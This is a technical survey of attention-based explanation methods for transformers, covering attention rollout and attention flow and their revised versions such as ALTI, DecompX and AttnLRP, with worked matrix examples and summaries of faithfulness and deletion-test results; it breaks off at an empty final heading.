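Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested explanations on 180 volunteers with no background in the field. They divided the volunteers into nine groups and showed them an image classifier's predictions about birds. One group saw no explanations, five saw heat maps of the important parts of each image, and three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how much the concept of stripes had mattered or what change to the image would have altered the prediction.

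The volunteers then predicted which images the classifier would get right. Those who had seen explanations based on concepts or on changes to the image did significantly better than those who had seen no explanation, but those who had seen heat maps did not. Volunteers rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9, and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

Despite the paper's title, these heat maps came from saliency methods, not attention weights. The classifier, VGG-16, is a convolutional network with no attention layer. Two of the methods use gradients of the class score, and another hides parts of the image. The study is therefore at least as much evidence against the methods Bastings and Filippova recommend as against attention. It also measured how useful the maps were, not how faithfully they reflected the classifier's computation.

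Akula and Zhu's results are still relevant to attention maps, which present information in the same form. A map can show where the evidence is without showing how the model used it, which may be why the volunteers learned so little from the birds. A map's appeal to people also doesn't indicate whether it is faithful. *ICE* tested explanations on a dataset in which people had marked the words that justify each answer. In all three language models it examined, the correlation between how well explanations matched those marks and how well they passed the deletion test was below 0.04.

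## How attention rollout and attention flow are computed

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout and attention flow to deal with the mixing of tokens that Brunner and colleagues had measured in BERT. Because of this mixing, attention to a position in a late layer is not the same as attention to the word at that position. Abnar and Zuidema illustrate the problem with a small transformer that reads "The key to the cabinets" and predicts whether the missing verb should be singular or plural. The answer depends on "key", but in the last layer the CLS token spreads its attention almost evenly over the sentence. In a blog post about the method, Abnar (2020) notes that the position of the missing verb attends mostly to "key" in the first layer, and that CLS attends mostly to the position of the verb in the third. Information about "key"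 can therefore reach CLS in two steps, which no single attention map shows. Rollout and flow both combine such steps into one score per input token, using only the attention weights.

### The rollout algorithm

Let $W^l$ be the average of the attention matrices of all the heads in layer $l$. (It is not one of the model's trained weight matrices.)

If one ignores value vectors and output matrices, an attention layer turns the residual streams $X$ into $X + W^l X = (W^l + I)X$, where the identity matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of $W^l + I$ sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it:

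$$A^l = 0.5\,W^l + 0.5\,I.$$

Rollout is the product of these matrices, with the top layer on the left:

$$R = A^L A^{L-1} \cdots A^1.$$

Entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of input token $j$ in position $i$ after the last layer. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, point out that the rows of every $A^l$ sum to 1 and that multiplication preserves this, so each row of $R$ also sums to 1 across the input tokens. To explain a classifier, one reads the CLS row.

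Take three tokens and two layers, with each position attending only to itself and earlier positions:

$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging each with the identity matrix gives

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

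In the top layer, position 3 takes 0.4 from position 2 and 0.6 from itself. Its rollout is therefore 0.4 × (0.25, 0.75, 0) + 0.6 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.16, 0.48, 0.36). Token 1 has a share of 0.16 even though position 3's top-layer weight on position 1 is zero, because positions 2 and 3 both took in some of token 1 in the first layer.

The same number comes from following paths. Token 1 can reach the last position through position 2 in the middle of the network, with a weight of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, or through position 3, with a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The path through position 1 has a weight of zero. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write out a small case of this kind and show that the sum over paths is the matrix product. For any number of layers,

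$$R_{ij} = \sum_{k_1, \ldots, k_{L-1}} A^L_{i\,k_{L-1}} \cdots A^2_{k_2 k_1}\, A^1_{k_1 j}.$$

With five tokens and 12 layers, about 49 million paths connect one input token to one final position. Matrix multiplication sums the weights of all these paths without listing them.

Multiplying the matrices in the wrong order, with $A^1$ on the left, gives (0.175, 0.465, 0.36) in the example, an incorrect result that still looks plausible. The identity matrix affects the result more. Without it, the last position would have (0.44, 0.52, 0.04), so most of token 3's share of 0.36 comes from the assumption that half of every vector stays at its own position. Nothing in the model determines that proportion, and Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà consider it a drawback that rollout gives the residual connection and attention equal influence.

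### What happens with depth

Because of the identity matrix, a position's own token keeps a share of at least $0.5^L$ after $L$ layers. This minimum is 0.25 after two layers but only 0.0002 after 12. Abnar and Zuidema saw the residual connections fade in the upper layers of their maps.

Rows also tend to become alike. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows have no token in common. In the example, the first and last rows of $R$, (1, 0, 0) and (0.16, 0.48, 0.36), differ by 1.68 in total, so the coefficient is 0.84. In an encoder with perfectly even attention, each layer would halve the coefficient, and after 12 layers it would be 0.0002, so every position would have practically the same rollout. When the coefficient is low, rollout can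 still rank the input tokens for the network as a whole but can hardly distinguish output positions. Biccari and colleagues found that the coefficient fell with depth in transformers they had trained to predict people's ages from metabolic measurements. They caution that this convergence alone is not evidence that the model has learned anything, since multiplying matrices of this kind can produce it.

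Convergence matters for how people display rollout. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses rollout on vision transformers that divide an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. It takes the CLS row, enlarges the grid to 224 × 224 pixels and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. If CLS drew equally on everything, each of the 196 patches would have a share of about 0.005. After rescaling, a map with shares from 0.0050 to 0.0052 and a map with shares from 0.001 to 0.05 both span the full range of colours. Printing the original range beside each map would let readers tell them apart.

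Rollout can also describe a single head. Abnar and Zuidema multiply the chosen head's attention matrix by the ordinary rollout of the layers below it. The result shows which input tokens contribute to the positions that the head attends to. Running rollout with only that head's number in every layer would be a mistake, because the model combines the outputs of all heads after each layer, and head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next.

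### Attention flow

Rollout treats an attention weight as a proportion. If the last position has a weight of 0.4 on position 2, rollout assumes that exactly 40 per cent of its content comes from there. Attention flow treats the same 0.4 as a capacity, the most that the link between the two positions can carry. An input token's score is its maximum flow, the largest amount that could travel from the token to the chosen position if no link carried more than its capacity and every position in between passed on exactly what it received. The capacities are the entries of $A^1$ and $A^2$, so flow includes the same allowance for the residual connection.

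A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so flow takes the minimum along a path where rollout takes the product. For the last position in the example:

| Input token | Through middle position 2 | Through middle position 3 | Flow | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | min(0.4, 0.25) = 0.25 | min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 2 | min(0.4, 0.75) = 0.40 | min(0.6, 0.3) = 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
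| 3 | min(0.4, 0) = 0 | min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The flows sum to 1.65. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) explain in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that flows need not sum to 1 because the algorithm runs separately for each input token, and each run can use the network's full capacity. Token 2's flow of 0.70 is therefore not a 70 per cent share.

Flow also separates tokens less sharply than rollout does. Token 2 has three times the rollout of token 1 but only twice the flow. The connection from a position to itself always has a capacity of at least 0.5, so a position's own token has a flow of at least 0.5 in a network of any depth. The lower bound on its rollout, however, shrinks towards zero as layers are added.

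Adding up the minima works here only because the paths from one token share no pipes. If we add a third layer in which the last position takes 0.1 from position 2 and 0.9 from itself, token 1 has four usable paths to the top, with minima of 0.1, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1, which sum to 0.55. But two of the paths run through the same pipe of width 0.1 at the top, and two leave token 1 through the same pipe of width 0.25, so the maximum flow is only 0.45. Finding the maximum flow in a full-sized model takes a maximum-flow algorithm, a standard tool from the study of networks.

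### Are the flows fair shares?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, gave a theoretical reason to prefer flow. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint payoff by giving each player the average amount they add across all the orders in which the players could join, so a player who never adds anything gets zero. They treated tokens as the players and the total flow as the payoff, and argued that attention flows are Shapley values while raw attention weights and rollout cannot be.

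Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow from the others in its layer unchanged. Metzger and colleagues object that tokens compete for capacity further along, and the worked example supports them. Token 1 alone can send 0.35 to the last position. But the connections into that position have a total capacity of 1, and tokens 2 and 3 can use all of it, so adding token 1 after them does not increase the total flow.

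Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) raise a different problem in *Generalized Attention Flow*. When a single maximum flow is computed for all the tokens together, it can often be divided among them in many ways. In the example, (0, 0.40, 0.60) and (0.35, 0.15, 0.50) are both maximum flows with a total of 1, and there is no basis for choosing between them, even though token 1 matters only in the second.

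Running the algorithm once per token avoids the ambiguity. Metzger and colleagues show that these separate flows are Shapley values if one defines the payoff as their sum, a result they call trivial. It is also little help in judging faithfulness, because the payoff is an amount of attention and not the model's prediction, so a token could have a fair share of the attention flow and no effect on the answer.

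### Computing costs

Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity of rollout as $O(d \cdot n^2)$ and that of flow as $O(d^2 \cdot n^4)$, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. Doubling the length of a text therefore multiplies the work by four for rollout and by 16 for flow. For 12 layers and 128 tokens, the formulas give about 197,000 for rollout and 39 billion for flow, though they describe orders of growth, not running times. The rollout formula fits the calculation of one output position, such as CLS. Calculating rollout for all positions with ordinary matrix multiplication takes about $d \cdot n^3$ steps, which is still far fewer than flow needs.

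When attention flow takes too long to compute, Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the network by skipping some inner layers, averaging neighbouring layers, or merging tokens that belong to one word, such as "predict" and "ed". Each shortcut changes the capacities, so the resulting scores only approximate the full flow.

### The verb-number test

To test the two methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained an encoder with six layers of eight heads to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural, and it reached 96 per cent accuracy. They measured the importance of each token with input gradients and with blank-out, a form of ablation that replaces the token with a marker for an unknown word. For 2,000 test sentences, they compared these scores with the attention, rollout and flow from CLS, using Spearman's rank correlation. Like Kendall's $\tau$, it runs from −1 to 1, but it is based on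 the distance between each token's positions in the two rankings.

| Layer | Blank-out: raw attention | Blank-out: rollout | Blank-out: flow | Gradient: raw attention | Gradient: rollout | Gradient: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
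| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the final layer, the correlation with blank-out was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This large improvement supports the idea that late attention maps are misleading because the token labelling each position no longer matches the information held there. The correlation with gradients improved less, from 0.46 for raw attention to 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

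However, raw attention in the first layer had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out, about the same as the best results for rollout and flow. Abnar and Zuidema mention this exception but don't pursue it. First-layer attention comes before any mixing, so on this task the first of the six layers alone would have given nearly the same ranking. First-layer attention also correlated with gradients about as well as final-layer rollout did (0.53 and 0.54), though flow did better than both.

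The fall from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout in the first layer is also odd, because the two differ there only by the identity matrix. Adding it halves every weight in the CLS row and then adds 0.5 to the weight of CLS on itself, which leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The whole fall must therefore come from CLS moving up the ranking. CLS loses its guaranteed share as the network gets deeper, so some of rollout's rise from 0.32 to 0.71 may come from CLS moving back down rather than from better tracing of the words. Repeating the comparison without CLS would show how much.

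Changing a word in two sentences gives a more direct check. The model correctly chose a singular verb after a phrase about an "article" on large "systems". Changing "article" to "articles" flipped its answer, and both methods gave "article" a high score, although they also gave one to "systems". In a sentence the model got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the subject of the missing verb. Making that noun singular flipped the answer, so the noun did affect the mistake.

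Results on an ordinary pretrained model were much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema applied the methods to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. Over 100 sentences, the final-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They describe rollout and flow as slightly better, but the correlations varied by about 0.2 from sentence to sentence, and differences of 0.04 or 0.05 in such a small sample may be due to chance. Even if the differences are real, a correlation of 0.14 is too low for the scores to replace gradients. Verb number depends mainly on one noun, while sentiment can depend on many words, which may partly explain the gap between the two tasks. The models also differed in size and training, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

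### Two pronouns and the paper's cautions

Abnar and Zuidema also looked at how a 24-layer BERT fills in a missing pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about ___ book", the model gave "his" a higher probability than "her", so they expected it to have attended to "author" and not to "Sara". Rollout and flow matched that expectation, but raw attention in the final layer did not, and raw attention varied a lot between layers. In "Mary convinced John of ___ love", the model gave "her" the higher probability, but only flow gave more weight to "Mary" than to "John", while raw attention and rollout gave more to "John".

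Abnar suggests that rollout went wrong on the second sentence because multiplying weights exaggerates the differences between tokens. That may be true, but the example can't establish it. The example compares rollout's scores with what a person would expect the model to look at, so it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. BERT might use "John" to rule out "his", for instance, and then a high score for "John" would be correct. Replacing "Mary" with "Peter" and recording the probability of "her" would show whether the name mattered.

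Abnar and Zuidema offer both methods as tools for visualisation and debugging, and warn that approximating information flow with attention weights involves many simplifying assumptions. They think these assumptions are why rollout's stricter accounting doesn't make it more accurate than flow. They tested the methods only on encoders, and say that scores in a decoder need normalising first, because the causal mask favours early tokens.

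Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, used attention flow to test whether their English–Chinese translation systems sometimes dropped a "not" because the word had failed to reach the decoder. Average flow from the decoder to the negation word was between 0.70 and 0.91 whether the system translated the word or dropped it. In one layer of the English-to-Chinese system, it was 0.89 for translated negations and 0.90 for dropped ones. The correlation between flow and the outcome never exceeded 0.15, so flow was useless for spotting the errors.

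Tang and colleagues conclude that the information about negation did reach the decoder. They suspect that the errors come from the training data, in which about 17 per cent of Chinese–English sentence pairs had a negation word on one side only. They may well be right about the training data, but the high flows are weak evidence that the information arrived, because a maximum flow is the most that the attention weights would allow through. A "not" could have a flow of 0.9 even if the value vectors carried very little information about it.

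## What attention rollout leaves out, its revised versions and its test results

Attention rollout ignores value vectors, and its fixed weight of 0.5 for the residual connection is also questionable. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* that attention in BERT has relatively little influence compared with the residual connection. If attention's real share were 0.1 in each of 12 layers, a position would keep at least 0.28 of its own token. With rollout's weight of 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.0002.

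Rollout also averages all the heads in a layer, which treats them as equally important, as Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025) note in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*. Suppose one head gives 0.9 of its attention to "France" and adds a vector of length 2 to the residual stream, while another gives 0.9 to a comma and adds a vector of length 0.02. Averaging the two heads gives both tokens a weight of about 0.45. The problem is worst in language models with many attention sinks, where the average mostly reflects heads that add almost nothing.

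Attention rollout leaves out the feed-forward layers. These layers cannot move information between positions, but they can amplify, erase or combine the information at each position. If a feed-forward layer turns information about "capital" and "France" into "Paris", the attention weights don't show how much each word contributed.

Every number in rollout's matrices is zero or positive, so the method cannot show evidence against an answer. In a review that calls the acting good and the plot dull, "good" counts against a negative verdict, but a high rollout score for "good" looks the same as one for "dull". Rollout also uses nothing from the output layer, so its map stays the same whichever output the user asks about. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the CLS row gives one map for both "cat" and "dog".

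*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) makes the more general objection that attention-based methods, including rollout, show how a model routes information internally but not how much a token influences the prediction.

### How weight drains to the first token

Another problem with rollout in decoders is that weight accumulates on the first token. The first position can attend only to itself, so it keeps all its weight, while every later position passes some weight to it in every layer. If each position divides its attention evenly among the tokens it can attend to, the second position's row in $A$ is (0.25, 0.75). After 12 layers, its score is $0.75^{12} \approx 0.03$ for its own token and 0.97 for the first. The third position's scores are (0.94, 0.05, 0.01), and both sets of scores would be the same for any three words.

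Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this for attention without a residual connection. They show that the share of token $j$ after $t$ layers is at most

$$C\,\big(1 - (j-1)\,\epsilon\big)^t,$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The proof relies on the softmax, which never gives an available token a weight of exactly zero, so some weight always leaks towards the start. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit for token 51 halves at every layer, while the limit for token 2 falls by only 1 per cent. Letting each position attend only to a few recent tokens slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If all positions can attend to the first $K$ tokens, the weight collects on those $K$ tokens together, and each of them keeps a real share.

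*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for the simplest case, in which every position attends evenly to all the tokens it can see and there is no residual connection. If $x$ is a token's place in a long prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence on the last position after $H$ layers has the density

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\Big(\ln \frac{1}{x}\Big)^{H-1}.$$

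With one layer, the density is flat, so the first tenth of the prompt has 10 per cent of the influence. Integrating the formula gives it a share of 33 per cent with two layers and 80 per cent with four.

The paper overstates this result when it says that it proves the true origin of attention sinks. Sinks have large attention weights in individual layers, but in this calculation no late position gives any token a large weight. The concentration comes only from multiplying the layers together. Gu and colleagues also saw sinks appear after at least 1,000 steps of training, so the mask alone can't explain them.

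Trained models do not behave as the attention-only theorem predicts. Their early tokens have a lot of influence, but so do their most recent ones. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the difference to the residual connection. They replace rollout's fixed half with a share $\lambda_t$ that can differ between layers:

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t\,A^{(t)}.$$

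Here $A^{(t)}$ is the attention matrix before any averaging with the identity. A smaller $\lambda_t$ and position encodings that favour nearby tokens both keep more weight on recent tokens, while the causal mask shifts weight towards the start of the text. Together they can produce a U-shaped profile, with the least influence in the middle. This resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make poor use of information halfway through a long prompt.

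Under assumptions that keep the model's weights bounded, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that rollout collapses onto the first token if the attention shares $\lambda_t$ add up to infinity, and doesn't if their sum is finite. Any fixed share, including the usual 0.5, therefore leads to collapse eventually. If the second token attends equally to itself and the first token, it keeps $1 - \lambda_t/2$ of its weight on itself in each layer. After 12 layers, it would still have 0.54 at $\lambda_t = 0.1$, but only 0.03 at $\lambda_t = 0.5$. If the shares fell as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, its weight would never fall below about 0.36, however deep the model was. The theorem doesn't establish that the shares in real models shrink like this. Real models also have finitely many layers, so the speed of the collapse matters more than the limit.

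Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda_t$ from the model's forward computation and compared the resulting profiles with influence measured by gradients and by blanking out tokens. They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much influence must be moved along the text, and how far, to make two profiles match. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 for attention without a residual connection and 0.09 for their version. Rollout with a fixed weight of one half did about as badly as attention alone.

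This is good evidence that the fixed half share rollout gives the residual connection causes much of its position bias. But in models with rotary position encodings, the revised matrices also account for value vectors and output matrices, so the new residual share may not explain all of the improvement. The comparison also used averages over many texts, so a method could correctly predict that early tokens usually matter and still pick the wrong early token in a given sentence.

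Someone who wants to keep ordinary rollout could divide each token's score by the score it would get from even attention. In the two-layer example from the previous section, the last position's rollout was (0.16, 0.48, 0.36). Even attention would give (0.32, 0.24, 0.44), so the ratios are 0.5, 2.0 and 0.8. The second token has twice the weight that the mask and the residual connection alone would give it. This works less well in deep models, because the even-attention scores of late tokens are close to zero and tiny differences can produce huge ratios.

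### Replacing attention weights with measured contributions

Ferrando and colleagues keep rollout's matrix multiplication but change what goes into the matrices. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), starts from the fact that the output $y_i$ of an attention block is a sum of vectors, one from each position, plus some constants. The vector from position $j$ is

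$$T_i(x_j) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, \mathbf{L} \sum_h W_O^h\, a_{ij}^h\, W_V^h\, x_j,$$

where $\mathbf{L}$ and $\sigma_i$ represent the layer normalisation. For $j = i$, the residual vector $x_i$ joins the sum before normalisation. This formula includes the value vectors, counts each head by what it adds, and measures the share of the residual connection instead of fixing it at half.

ALTI then scores each vector by its closeness to the output. It uses the Manhattan length $\|\cdot\|_1$, the sum of a vector's absolute coordinates:

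$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}.$$

If three tokens contribute (3, 0), (2, 2) and (−1, −1), the output is (4, 1), which has a Manhattan length of 5. Their distances from the output are 2, 3 and 7. Subtracting these from 5 and replacing the negative result with zero gives 3, 2 and 0, or 0.6, 0.4 and 0 as shares of the total. Under ordinary vector length, the third token would get about 20 per cent of the total, even though it points away from the output. Ferrando and colleagues chose Manhattan distance partly because massive activations dominate any measure that squares the coordinates.

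The contributions in each layer $l$ form a matrix $C^l$, and ALTI multiplies these matrices as rollout does: $R = C^L \cdots C^1$. Ferrando and colleagues tested it on sentiment classification and subject–verb agreement, using BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. They removed up to half of the tokens, highest-scoring first, and measured the drop in the predicted probability. They also kept only the highest-scoring tokens and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. ALTI beat rollout and several gradient methods in every combination they report. The margins were small for short sentences and much larger for long reviews.

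ALTI still ignores feed-forward layers, and a contribution of zero can mean either that a token added nothing or that it pushed in the opposite direction to the output. A similar method, GlobEnc (Modarressi and colleagues, 2022), scores each token by the Euclidean length $\|T_i(x_j)\|_2$. It also accounts for the layer normalisation that follows the feed-forward network, but not for the network itself.

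DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids multiplying matrices of scores. It splits the residual stream at each position into one vector per input token,

$$x_i^l = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^l,$$

and carries these vectors separately through every layer and the final classifier. In the feed-forward layers, it replaces the nonlinear function with a straight line through zero that gives the right total for the current input. If two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to a number that the function turns from 2 into 1.95, the line has a slope of 0.977 and the contributions become 2.93 and −0.98. At the end, each token has a positive or negative score for each class. The scores add up correctly, but that doesn't make the division between tokens the only reasonable one. When the output depends on a combination of two words, the straight line is a choice about how to share the credit.

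### Making the map depend on the answer

Gradients offer another way to connect the map to a particular class. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf replace each layer's matrix with

$$\bar A^l = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{l,h} \odot R^{l,h}\big)^+$$

and multiply the results. $\nabla A^{l,h}$ contains the gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to each attention weight. $R^{l,h}$ contains relevance scores, which the method obtains by passing the logit backwards through the network. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. A head that doesn't affect the logit has gradients near zero and so adds little, however sharp its attention.

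A simpler version, gradient-weighted rollout, uses the attention weights in place of the relevance scores. Suppose CLS gives a weight of 0.5 to a patch of rice and 0.5 to a patch of noodles. For a rice dish, the gradients might be 0.8 and −0.2, so the weighted values are 0.4 and 0, since negative products are set to 0. For pad thai, the gradients might be reversed, and the map would then show only the noodles.

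Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tried this on a vision transformer trained to recognise food. The maps highlighted rice for the rice class and noodles for the noodle class, and starting from the class's probability instead of its logit separated the two more sharply. The change made little difference when one class was much more probable than the others. Because the team judged these maps by eye on a few images, the results show that the maps are plausible but don't establish that they are faithful.

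AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) dispenses with rollout. It belongs to a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation, which start with the output score and divide it among the inputs of each operation in turn. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) set out its rules for attention in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. Where a head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, half of the relevance goes to the weights and half to the values. If a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to tokens with values of 2 and −1, its output is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. With a relevance of 1 to distribute, the value side receives 0.64 for the first token and −0.14 for the second, which sum to a half. The other half goes to the attention weights and then through the softmax, which AttnLRP approximates with a straight line:

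$$R_{Z_j} = Z_j\Big(R_{A_j} - A_j\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big).$$

AttnLRP passes relevance $R$ from the attention weights $A_j$ back through the softmax to the scores $Z_j$, and from there to the queries and keys. It can therefore credit a token both for attracting attention and for the content it supplies, whereas rollout can't separate the two.

Attention flow also has a revised version, Generalized Attention Flow, in which Azarkhalili and Libbrecht change the capacities and then force a unique division of the flow among the tokens. For the capacities it offers three choices, each averaged over heads: the attention weights $A$, the positive part of their gradients $(\nabla A)^+$, or the positive part of the product, $(A \odot \nabla A)^+$. Instead of simply maximising the total flow $F$, it solves

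$$\max_f\ F + \mu \sum_e \big[\ln f_e + \ln(u_e - f_e)\big],$$

where $f_e$ is the flow through pipe $e$, $u_e$ is its capacity, and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall towards minus infinity as a pipe becomes empty or full, so the solution stays away from both extremes, and only one solution is best. In the example from the previous section, the new method would not choose the division (0, 0.40, 0.60), because that leaves token 1 with nothing.

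Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, and they report that one version beat other methods in most of their text-classification tests. However, the logarithmic penalty, rather than the transformer, makes the flow unique. A different penalty could select a different flow, and nothing in the model would justify choosing one over the other. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's algorithms also omit the identity matrix that ordinary attention flow adds for the residual connection.

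| Method | Residual connection | Value vectors | Feed-forward layers | Evidence against a class | Class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | fixed at half | no | no | no | no |
| Herasimchyk and colleagues | estimated per layer | in some models | no | no | no |
| GlobEnc | measured | yes | normalisation only | no | no |
| ALTI | measured | yes | no | no | no |
| DecompX | measured | yes | yes | yes | yes |
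| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | identity matrix | through gradients | through gradients | set to zero | yes |
| AttnLRP | relevance passed back | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Generalized Attention Flow, with gradients | omitted | through gradients | through gradients | set to zero | yes |

### How a deletion test works

Most recent tests of rollout use images. In a deletion test, the researcher blanks out parts of the image from highest-scoring to lowest and records the probability of the model's original answer at each step. The result is the area under the probability curve, and lower is better. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as each quarter of the image disappears, the area is 0.30. If a random order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.55, so the scores identify pixels that matter. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring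 parts first, so a larger area is better.

Kurek and colleagues use a related pair of tests that measure accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first should make accuracy fall quickly, while removing the lowest-scoring pixels first should barely change it. The second test detects maps that give a few important pixels high scores but rank the rest badly.

All these tests must replace the missing pixels with something, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested rollout on maps of silicon wafers, where each pixel shows whether a chip is working or defective and the model has to recognise the pattern of defects. They applied rollout to ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. They used Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by the gradient of the class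 score, for two convolutional networks and for Swin-Tiny, a transformer that computes attention within small windows.

They also tried RISE, which hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and gives high scores to the regions that tend to be visible when the model is confident. RISE doesn't use the model's internals. The second dataset contained photographs of manufactured objects and materials, which the models had to classify as good or defective. The deletion scores below come from one training run of each model.

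| Model and explanation | Wafers, filled with zeros | Wafers, blurred | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| ViT-Tiny, RISE | 0.093 | not tested | 0.656 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

On the wafers, with zeros as the fill, rollout did much better than Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM scored 0.492 on the same ViT-Tiny, so the gap doesn't seem to come only from the rows comparing different models. But Grad-CAM was a weak baseline. On ResNet18 and DenseNet121, it did about as well as a random order, which scored 0.498 and 0.508 respectively.

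Rollout is more usefully compared with the attention from CLS in ViT-Tiny's last layer alone, which averaged 0.367 over three training runs. Full rollout averaged 0.211, and lower is better, so multiplying attention across layers improved the map here, as Abnar and Zuidema intended. RISE scored better still, so rollout missed pixels that the model was using.

Filling with blurred pixels removed rollout's advantage. Jia and colleagues suggest that rollout marks small, precise spots, and that blurring a small spot with its surroundings can leave enough of the defect for the model to recognise. Filling with zeros removes the defect completely. Zero is also a natural fill in this dataset because it marks pixels where there is no wafer, but the training data had no wafers with a hole in the middle.

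On the photographs, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four models' own methods. Jia and colleagues think pretraining may be the reason. The wafer models learned from scratch, while the photograph models had first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, so their attention may still have been only partly suited to finding defects. Another possibility is that the deletion test works badly on this task. The test images were all defective, and the model may still classify a product as defective when patches are missing. The probability it gives to "defective" would then stay high whatever order the patches were removed in, which would help explain why RISE, which did so well on the wafers, scored between 0.709 and 0.938 on the other three models.

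RISE's advantage over rollout is also less certain on the photographs than on the wafers. When Jia and colleagues used masks with a finer grid, RISE's score on ViT-Tiny, where lower is better, rose from 0.656 to 0.989 and 0.914, both worse than rollout's 0.770. The two finer-grid scores come from 50 images instead of 200.

The rollout maps overlapped most with the defects people had marked in the photographs, scoring 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other models. An inspector would probably have preferred the rollout maps, but they were the least faithful of the four by the deletion test.

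### Stable but almost flat

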